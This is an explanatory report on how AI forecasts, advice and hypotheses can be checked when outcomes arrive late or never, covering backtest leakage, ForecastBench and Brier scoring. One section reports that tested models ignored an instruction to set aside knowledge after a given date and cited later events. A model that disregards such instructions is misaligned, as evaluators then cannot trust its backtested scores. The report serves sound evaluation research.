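# Verifying AI claims whose outcomes arrive late or are never observed

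## Why some AI claims cannot be checked when they are made

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to forecast events, estimate risks, propose scientific hypotheses and give advice. Whether a system's claim is right depends on a fact about the world, called the outcome. People often have to decide whether to rely on a claim before they can observe its outcome, and some outcomes are never observed. They then have to use other evidence, such as the system's record on earlier cases or experts' assessments of its reasoning. How useful that evidence is depends a good deal on why the outcome is missing.

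In mathematics, everything needed to check a claim can be available when the claim is made. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As the Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to confirm that the argument has no gaps.

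One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), recalls that bugs in Lean's kernel once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He also observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting by then, while several without one had. Nobody had to understand the argument before it was checked, and Alpöge admitted to presenting it before mastering the mathematics around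 it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The file contains everything that determines whether the proof is valid. Other claims depend on facts outside the text. For example, an AI system might put the probability that a fusion power station will be supplying a national grid in 2040 at 0.7, estimate for a judge the chance that a defendant would reoffend if released before trial, or advise a thirty-year-old accountant to retrain as a nurse. Anyone can read the reasoning behind these claims today and may find mistakes in it, but reading it cannot settle whether the claims are right.

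### Four ways an outcome can be missing

The fusion forecast has a delayed outcome. Anyone can check it in 2040, but an investor has to decide now. The gap between a prediction and its outcome is the horizon, here about fourteen years. In the meantime, the investor can use the system's record on questions that events have already settled or will settle within months. Sometimes an early measurement, called a surrogate outcome, can stand in for the late one, as when a cancer trial uses tumour shrinkage to predict survival. Relying on this evidence means assuming that skill over a short horizon carries over to a long one.

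Waiting cannot always settle a prediction that a defendant will commit a new offence if released. If the judge grants release, the court can later learn whether the defendant offends again, or at least whether the police make a new arrest. If the judge orders detention, nobody learns what the defendant would have done. Collecting records for another ten years would not fill in these missing outcomes, and they are not missing at random, since judges tend to release the people who look safer. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A system could have an excellent record on released defendants and still be badly wrong about those whom judges detain. Evidence about detained defendants has to come from similar defendants who were released.

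The career advice is harder again, because it compares two lives. Write $Y_{\text{nurse}}$ for how well things would go for the accountant as a nurse and $Y_{\text{accountant}}$ for how well they would go without the change. The advice amounts to the claim that

$$Y_{\text{nurse}} > Y_{\text{accountant}}.$$

The accountant will either retrain or not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the choice that was not made. A prediction about release can be fully tested on each released defendant, but the advice to the accountant depends on comparing both outcomes, so no one person's records can fully test it, however good they are. If a lottery decides who receives the advice, the difference between the two groups' average results estimates whether the advice helps on average, but it does not show whether retraining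 was the right choice for this accountant.

No event would ever settle some claims, such as an AI system's judgment that a line of research rests on a sound concept or that one theory of punishment is fairer than another. Specialists may be just as divided after years of further work, and it is hard to name an observation that would make either side concede. People can still check such claims indirectly, by asking whether the system's answers are consistent with each other, whether independent judges agree with them, and whether the reasoning survives expert scrutiny. They can also test the same methods of judging on problems whose answers the researchers know. A false claim can pass all these checks, so they provide weaker support than an observed outcome would.

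Of these claims, only the fusion forecast can be checked just by waiting. Real claims often have more than one of these problems. The defendant's trial may be a year away, so that outcome is late as well as selectively visible. An outcome can also be recorded where outsiders are not allowed to see it, such as in a private company's accounts. Checking the claim then requires access, which a contract or a law can sometimes provide.

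### Scoring a probability

Many of these claims are probabilities, and one outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. A forecaster who says 0.8 expects such events not to happen one time in five. The Brier score, a common measure for these forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Evaluators average the score over many forecasts.

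The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$. The score the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. A forecaster whose true belief is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and result, without squaring, exaggeration would improve the expected score by lowering it from 0.42 for saying 0.7 to 0.30 for claiming certainty.

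A Brier score means little by itself because it depends partly on how unpredictable the event is, which the term $q(1-q)$ measures. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair can do no better than 0.25, while a forecaster of sunrises scores close to zero without any skill. Systems can therefore be compared fairly only on the same questions or on questions of similar difficulty.

### Ranking, calibration and decision value

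A good average score doesn't always show what a system is useful for. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, separates three questions that people often treat as one. Does the system rank cases correctly, giving higher probabilities to those where the event later happens? Are its probabilities calibrated, so that events given a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time? And does acting on its output lead to better results than what people would otherwise have done?

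A system can be well calibrated but rank people poorly, or the reverse. Suppose 1,000 defendants are all released and 200 reoffend. System A gives every defendant a probability of 0.2, which is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. System B gives 0.6 to each of the 200 who will reoffend and 0.5 to each of the other 800. It ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities imply 520 reoffenders. A has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.232 (lower is better). An official planning for the total number of new offences should prefer A, while a judge deciding whom to release should prefer B. B would be easy to correct by changing every 0.6 to 1 and every 0.5 to 0, but nobody would know to make that correction without the outcomes.

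Even a repaired System B might have no practical value. Judges might already have identified the same 200 people without it, or detention might cause people to lose their jobs and lead to more crime later. Decision value always depends on a comparison with what would have happened in the same cases under a policy that nobody followed, even in a field where the outcome of every prediction is eventually known.

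A study can provide weak evidence about how well a system ranks outcomes and none about whether it is calibrated or improves decisions. Manchuliantsau tested RouteCast, a system that ranks business strategies, on 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014 whose outcomes were known. Of these, 6 counted as successes and 15 as failures. RouteCast's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.756, where guessing gives 0.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, so the result is compatible with both guessing and near-perfect ranking. A language model judging the same companies reached 0.678 when their identities were hidden and 0.761 when they were visible. That gap is consistent with leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reached a system that was not supposed to have it, but with so few companies it could also be chance. The sample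 did not match the real frequency of success among start-ups, and nobody invested on the system's advice, so Manchuliantsau makes no claim about calibration or better decisions.

### More claims than anyone can test

AI has made hypotheses easier to produce, but in much of science testing one takes about as much work as before. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Codreanu, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab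 experiments*, said that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

These are scientists' own impressions, and most of them did not report a growing backlog. Hall adds that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. Codreanu suspects that many are at least worth considering. A backlog matters less if its hypotheses are bad, but a laboratory cannot be sure whether they are until it tests some of them.

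AI claims are harder to check in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits Lean with making validation much easier in theoretical computer science and argues that other sciences need to clear similar bottlenecks before they can speed up as much. To check a predicted protein function, by contrast, someone has to build the protein and test it in a living system. In the survey, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. AI may shorten some of this work, for instance by matching patients to clinical trials so that recruitment goes faster, but a trial that measures five-year survival will still need five years after the last patient joins.

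Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), retelling a feature in *Nature*, describes how the biochemist Anna Pertl asked Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system, for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Pertl and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken certain protein clusters for the drug when they were the target. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107 of them. The remaining strategy was to glue the clusters together, whereas the laboratory had been thinking of dissolving them. The 107 rejections are also claims, and the system made them without any experiments. A laboratory that tests only the remaining strategy will never find out whether one of the others would have worked.

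Scientists seem to be letting AI systems influence which questions they pursue. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the system to propose what to investigate. On average, they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. They may have checked other answers outside the chat. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

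The rest of this report covers substitutes for a missing outcome, starting with tests on past events, because their outcomes already exist. It then turns to forecasts recorded in advance, early measurements, partly observed outcomes and records from use, which all have some connection to real results. Next are methods that remain available when no outcome will ever arrive: consistency checks, agreement between judges, experiments with a known hidden answer, and expert judgement. The report then discusses how much evidence regulators and safety reviewers ask for, and finally what conclusions all this evidence can support.

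## Tests on past events whose outcomes are known

In a backtest, a system predicts past events as if from an earlier date. To test how well a system forecasts politics, a tester might choose 1 March 2024, collect questions that people could have asked that day and whose answers have since become known, and let the system use only information from before then. The system gives a probability for each question. The tester already has the outcomes, so can compute the Brier scores at once.

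A live test records predictions before the events and scores them afterwards, so it takes as long as the events do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live testing the gold standard but consider it too slow for developers who want to compare each new model with the last. A backtest requires no waiting, even for long horizons. For example, a question from 2010 about 2020 can test a ten-year forecast today.

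Economists routinely test statistical models in a similar way. They fit a model to the data up to one quarter, forecast the next, add that quarter's data and repeat, so each forecast uses only earlier data. This routine does not suit large language models, because developers train them once on a huge body of text, much of it written after the events in the test. The score means little if the system had access to the answers, which can happen in several ways.

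### How the answers get in

A backtest can leak an answer even when the system has no information about the event. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester includes this question in a 2025 backtest because its outcome is already known, the answer must be no, since nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. A system that works out the test's date can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

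Paleka and colleagues found questions in published datasets whose answers could be inferred from the fact that they had resolved early. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by then only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in their dataset had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, though this leaves fewer questions.

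Some researchers write their questions afterwards from news reports. This creates a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened, often things nobody would have thought to ask about. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they admit the judgment is subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in them.

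Web searches can also reveal outcomes. Many forecasting systems use search engines, and testers rely on the engine's date filter to hide later pages. But websites update old pages without changing the date, and new comments or sidebars appear beside old articles. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

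In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much of the reasoning behind models' forecasts came from after the permitted date. They split the explanation of each forecast into single claims, checked when each claim first became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. The three tested models could not have memorised the outcomes of 827 questions, because these resolved after all three models' training had ended. On these questions, at most 0.6% of the reasoning that drove the forecasts came from after the permitted date when the models had no search, compared with between 16.7% and 18.5% when they had date-filtered search. These shares do not measure how many answers leaked, since a late claim does not have to reveal the outcome, but they show that the filter failed to keep out later information.

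Their remedy is to check the date of every claim, discard the late ones, search again, and base the final forecast only on the claims that pass. This reduced the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On older questions, whose outcomes the model could also have memorised, it cut the share for Qwen3.5-35B from 13.1% to 1.8%. The model's Brier score got worse, from 0.146 to 0.161, as expected if some of its accuracy had come from leaked information.

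Testers can avoid the live web by giving the system a frozen collection of documents, and Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping such collections for different periods. *Bench to the Future* (2025), a benchmark from the forecasting company FutureSearch, pairs each past question with its own stored web pages, which the system searches instead. This keeps later edits to those pages from reaching the system. It does not help if the people choosing the pages know the outcome and favour pages that turned out to matter, and it does not remove anything from the model's memory.

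To keep a model from recalling the outcomes, testers usually choose events from after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text supposedly ends. Developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Choosing events from after the model's release date is safer, provided that the developer does not later add recent facts to the model's standing instructions.

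### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Testing a model only on events after its release date leaves few outcomes to check, especially in economics, where many figures appear only once a quarter. Researchers have therefore often told the model to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models follow this instruction.

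Researchers told each model that it was, for instance, 15 May 2005, gave it the current American interest rate, economic growth and price inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told the model to ignore everything else after May 2002. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. A model that had ignored its later knowledge should treat the two requests the same way. The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version.

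All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three economic measures, and the differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the figures for November 2008 carried their real date, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession. They gave higher forecasts when the same figures were dated 2030.

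This shows that the models disobeyed the instruction, but not necessarily that they used the outcome. In the 2008 case, they often drew on events between the 2005 limit and the forecast date, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to anything after the forecast date in the explanations they read. In a second test, they moved the limit up to the forecast date, and the models failed again. Qwen3, supposedly writing in August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

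A model might also respond to the date itself, for example by expecting different growth in different months. The researchers tried various future dates and found some effects of this kind, but most were smaller than the gap between real and fake dates. Passing the test would not prove that a model's forecasts were free of later knowledge, because that knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

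### Why better scores before the cutoff do not prove leakage

Testers often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this inference fails, because models also have more legitimate knowledge about some periods than others. Training text covers the recent past more densely, and a model's knowledge becomes outdated after the cutoff.

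Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier score with a human crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and an auditor using the usual check would have wrongly concluded that answers had leaked. The length of the test period had caused the apparent leakage. When all five models answered questions from the same short period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank and none was significant. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

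Collecting more questions would not solve this. Let $m$ be a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff, $m_0$ the score that it would have had using legitimate knowledge only, and $L$ the improvement due to leakage. Then

$$m = m_0 - L.$$

The backtest measures only $m$. Suppose $m$ is 0.15 and the score after the cutoff is 0.20 (lower is better). The model may have known more about the earlier period, in which case $m_0 = 0.15$ and $L = 0$. Or it may have been no better informed, in which case $m_0 = 0.20$ and $L = 0.05$. A million more questions would make the estimate of $m$ more precise but would not separate $m_0$ from $L$. Equal scores before and after the cutoff would not rule out leakage either, since the earlier questions might have been harder and leakage might have made up the difference.

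### How much a partial leak is worth

A model does not have to remember an answer outright for its score to improve. Let $h$ be the forecast that it would honestly have made and $y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

$$p = (1-w)h + wy.$$

With $w = 0$ there is no leakage, and with $w = 1$ the model simply repeats the answer. The remaining distance to the outcome is $(1-w)$ times the honest distance. The Brier score squares that distance, so if the honest score is $b = (h-y)^2$, the score with leakage is $(1-w)^2 b$. The improvement is therefore

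$$b - (1-w)^2 b = b\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.5, the event happens, and the leaked signal has weight $w = 0.5$. The forecast becomes 0.75, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, a 75% reduction. With $w = 0.3$, the score still falls by 51%.

The formula also implies that leakage improves the score most when the outcome is a surprise. If a model would have assigned an event a probability of 0.9 without the leak and the event happens, a leak with $w = 0.5$ improves its score by only 0.0075. If it would have assigned 0.1, the same leak improves its score by 0.6075, or 81 times as much. An auditor who reports only the share of contaminated questions can therefore badly misjudge the effect on the score.

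Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of one model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 past questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Zhang and Stadie also varied how many times a document appeared. One appearance improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 appearances improved it by 0.063. When no document appeared, the two copies did equally well, within the margin of error. With 64 appearances, the gain grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted an even larger gain on the hardest fifth, because it assumes the same $w$ everywhere and the model absorbed less of the most surprising answers.

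The formula also assumes that leaked information never misleads. However, *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) found that numerical forecasting models were usually more accurate when trained only on data from before the forecast date than when their training data ran later. Across 13 international markets, the median difference favoured the versions trained without later data in all 20 combinations of model and horizon. These models predict series of numbers, so the result may not carry over to language models that have read the answer in a newspaper. Still, it means that exposure to later data is not enough to show that a score is too good.

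### Measuring the leak from outside the backtest

Scores alone cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, so Zhang and Stadie use outside information. If the model's training cutoff date is reliable, they compare questions from about 90 days on either side and look for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff. A jump would suggest leakage, because a model can have memorised outcomes only from before the cutoff, whereas legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training text.

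The method is better at detecting a leak than at measuring its size. In the experiment with planted answers, the contaminated copy showed a jump of 0.052 and the clean copy one of 0.012, but the contaminated copy's real average gain was only 0.024. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model leaned towards "no" on everything and scored worse on later questions, which may explain much of the excess. In other cases the jump could be too small, since little text about the last few weeks before a cutoff may have reached the training data.

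The other method uses a control model that cannot have memorised any of the answers. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.06 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, while the control's is 0.04 better. The control's 0.04 must come from legitimate knowledge, so the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leak. A tester can correct the backtest by adding 0.02 to the tested model's Brier score on the earlier questions. The control can be a weaker forecaster overall, but its knowledge has to age in the same way as the tested model's, which testers cannot fully check. With a well-matched control, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in a Qwen model. When they deliberately used the old and much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead, the estimated leak rose to 0.055.

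With matched controls, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check. But their tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.10, and in the planted experiment even sixteen copies of the answer had an effect of only about 0.04.

A comparison of GPT-5.5 with older OpenAI models found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The older models had recorded their forecasts before the events, so those forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with two other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which could be chance. But those models had January 2026 cutoffs and might have memorised the same answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

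### Hiding names and setting a baseline

Testers can also try to stop a model from recognising the case. In the RouteCast pilot, which tested how well a language model ranked start-ups, Manchuliantsau removed company names, web addresses, investors and obvious brand cues. The model ranked the start-ups somewhat better when it could see these details, but the 95% confidence intervals for its AUC overlap heavily, running from 0.419 to 0.897 without them and from 0.515 to 0.944 with them. The sample contains only 90 pairs of one success and one failure, and the gap between the two scores amounts to about seven or eight pairs. The score without identifying details may also be too high, since distinctive facts in a description can identify a company without its name.

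A system can also score above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, without remembering or forecasting anything specific. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave language models only a date and asked them about American economic growth at that time. Some of the models had been trained only on text written before the period, so they could not know the answers, but they still reached an AUC of up to 0.64 from general expectations about dates and eras. A score of 0.64 on this task therefore doesn't show that a modern model remembers the outcomes. Most modern models did recall which years had strong growth, when measured on the same questions against the models trained only on earlier text.

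### Models that have read only old text

None of these methods can backtest a current frontier model over decades, because its training text runs almost to the present. To test a twenty-year forecast on known outcomes, researchers need a model whose knowledge stops at least twenty years ago. Some have started to build such models from historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, the largest such model they know of, on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

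In principle, a researcher could ask talkie for the probabilities of events in 1935, 1950 and 1980 and see how its accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Its developers also want to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or photocopying. So far they have published a more indirect test, which used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured how surprising the text was to talkie, meaning how little probability it gave to the words. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

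Talkie's surprise at a description of a later event can come from words that did not exist in 1930 as well as from how hard the event was to predict, so it is not yet a measure of forecasting skill. Levine and colleagues say that they are still developing tests of how forecasts get worse over longer horizons. Talkie's answers in conversation are also hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely, but that a spark could set off Europe's "smouldering animosities" at any moment. Because this answer gives no probability, it would fit either outcome fairly well.

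Comparisons between such models should also account for how well each predicts text from its own time. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930 and measures how many bits each needs per byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Talkie needs 41% more bits for text from after its cutoff than for text from before it. TimeCapsuleLLM, a much smaller model that ends in 1875, needs only 19% more, but it predicts later text worse than talkie does, at 1.960 bits per byte against 1.605. Its increase is small only because it is also bad at predicting text from its own time.

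Even talkie is small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It does worse on average than a model of the same design that its developers trained on modern web text, even when questions that would make no sense in 1930 are excluded. This may be partly because software had to transcribe the old pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on the output of conventional transcription software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. The developers estimate that they can collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even if such a model forecast badly over thirty years, a much stronger one might still do well.

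Some later information has got into talkie anyway. A 1925 book can carry an introduction from 1960, and library records can give the wrong date. The developers built a filter to catch such text, but talkie still has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This would contaminate its answers to many of the most interesting questions about the 1930s and 1940s.

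Even with a perfectly clean model, many questions depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 American politics from 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on who wins. A system that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each gets a Brier score of 0.25. A system that picks one candidate and answers every question as if that candidate were certain to win gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise. Its expected score is much worse, at 0.5, but if several systems do this, one of them will probably come first. Hundreds of questions to talkie about the 1940s could likewise depend on whether war breaks out in Europe, which has only one outcome to test against.

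## Forecasts recorded before the event

A live test avoids leakage because the answer does not exist yet when the system makes its forecast. The organisers publish questions with exact rules for deciding the answers, and entrants submit probabilities by a deadline. To keep the wait short, nearly all live tests ask about the next few weeks or months.

A forecaster also has to commit in advance to which forecasts will count. If a company runs twenty versions of its system and later publishes only the best one's record, that record exaggerates the system's skill, even though every forecast in it was made before the event.

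Trading profits have the same weakness. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The Hindustan Times puts the sum at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Skill may well explain the return, but luck could too. Someone who staked everything on sixteen fair coin tosses in a row would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of turning $35 into $2.3 million, so if 100,000 people tried it, one or two would probably succeed. Luck is a more likely explanation when a trader is picked out because of an exceptional return than when the trader is chosen beforehand.

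### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a public live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. Its questions come from two sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Software generates the dataset questions from templates and data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from four platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events. One example is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

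Dataset questions suit language models because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar changes have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, considers market questions a better measure of human-like judgment because they often concern novel, one-off events.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the scoring code and data, each round has 250 questions of each type. For market questions, entrants also see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which works as the crowd's probability. The leaderboard updates nightly as more questions resolve.

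A new system first appears on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions once at least 225 of them have resolved, usually after about ten days. It must wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard because early rankings on market questions are unstable. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the scores have to account for difficulty. For a market question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due, $b_{\text{market}}$, from the entrant's own, $b$:

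$$\text{adjusted score} = b - b_{\text{market}}.$$

A negative result means the entrant beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well models did on them.

The comparison includes little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score, so half of the superforecasters' score depends on those 57 questions.

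### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

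A small sample can hide a real difference between two forecasters in either direction, so a high p-value does not show that they are equally good. The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, because many confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It also warned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time.

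Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, mainly disputes that extrapolation in its reply, *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Earlier randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. The leaderboard uses the median of the 39 forecasts, which cancels some individual mistakes but cannot include what the forecasters would have learned from each other. Human forecasters can also use much better AI research tools now than in 2024. Parity with the 2024 group therefore does not show how AI would compare with a team of forecasters working together today.

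Good Judgment also objects to the benchmark's questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can settle from a sports database. The company's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. This limits what the benchmark can show about such questions, but it gives no reason to think that the AI systems' scores are wrong on the questions it does include.

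The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations listed market trackers among its main sources.

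Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage on that question was tiny, because a 92% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and a 100% forecast gets 0. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it would take a long time to distinguish differences of this size from luck.

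### Has anyone beaten the market price?

Copying a market price is a good way to get a high score. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

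ForecastBench runs its own basic models both with and without the market price. Dominus found that these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it on ForecastBench's published index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models have fewer tools than the leading entrants, so they probably depend on the price more. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

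Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The analysis describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and had a better Brier score (0.0767 against 0.0843). An entrant who copied the displayed price would therefore have lost by 0.0076 on average. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the displayed price, but this count does not show how many of the other 69 were lucky.

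Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a clear advantage over the market. Cassi's average Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was better by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Either result would be statistically significant on its own. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none had a real advantage, about two would look this good by chance.

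Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve separate treatment because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out after seeing it at the top of a leaderboard that used many of the same forecasts.

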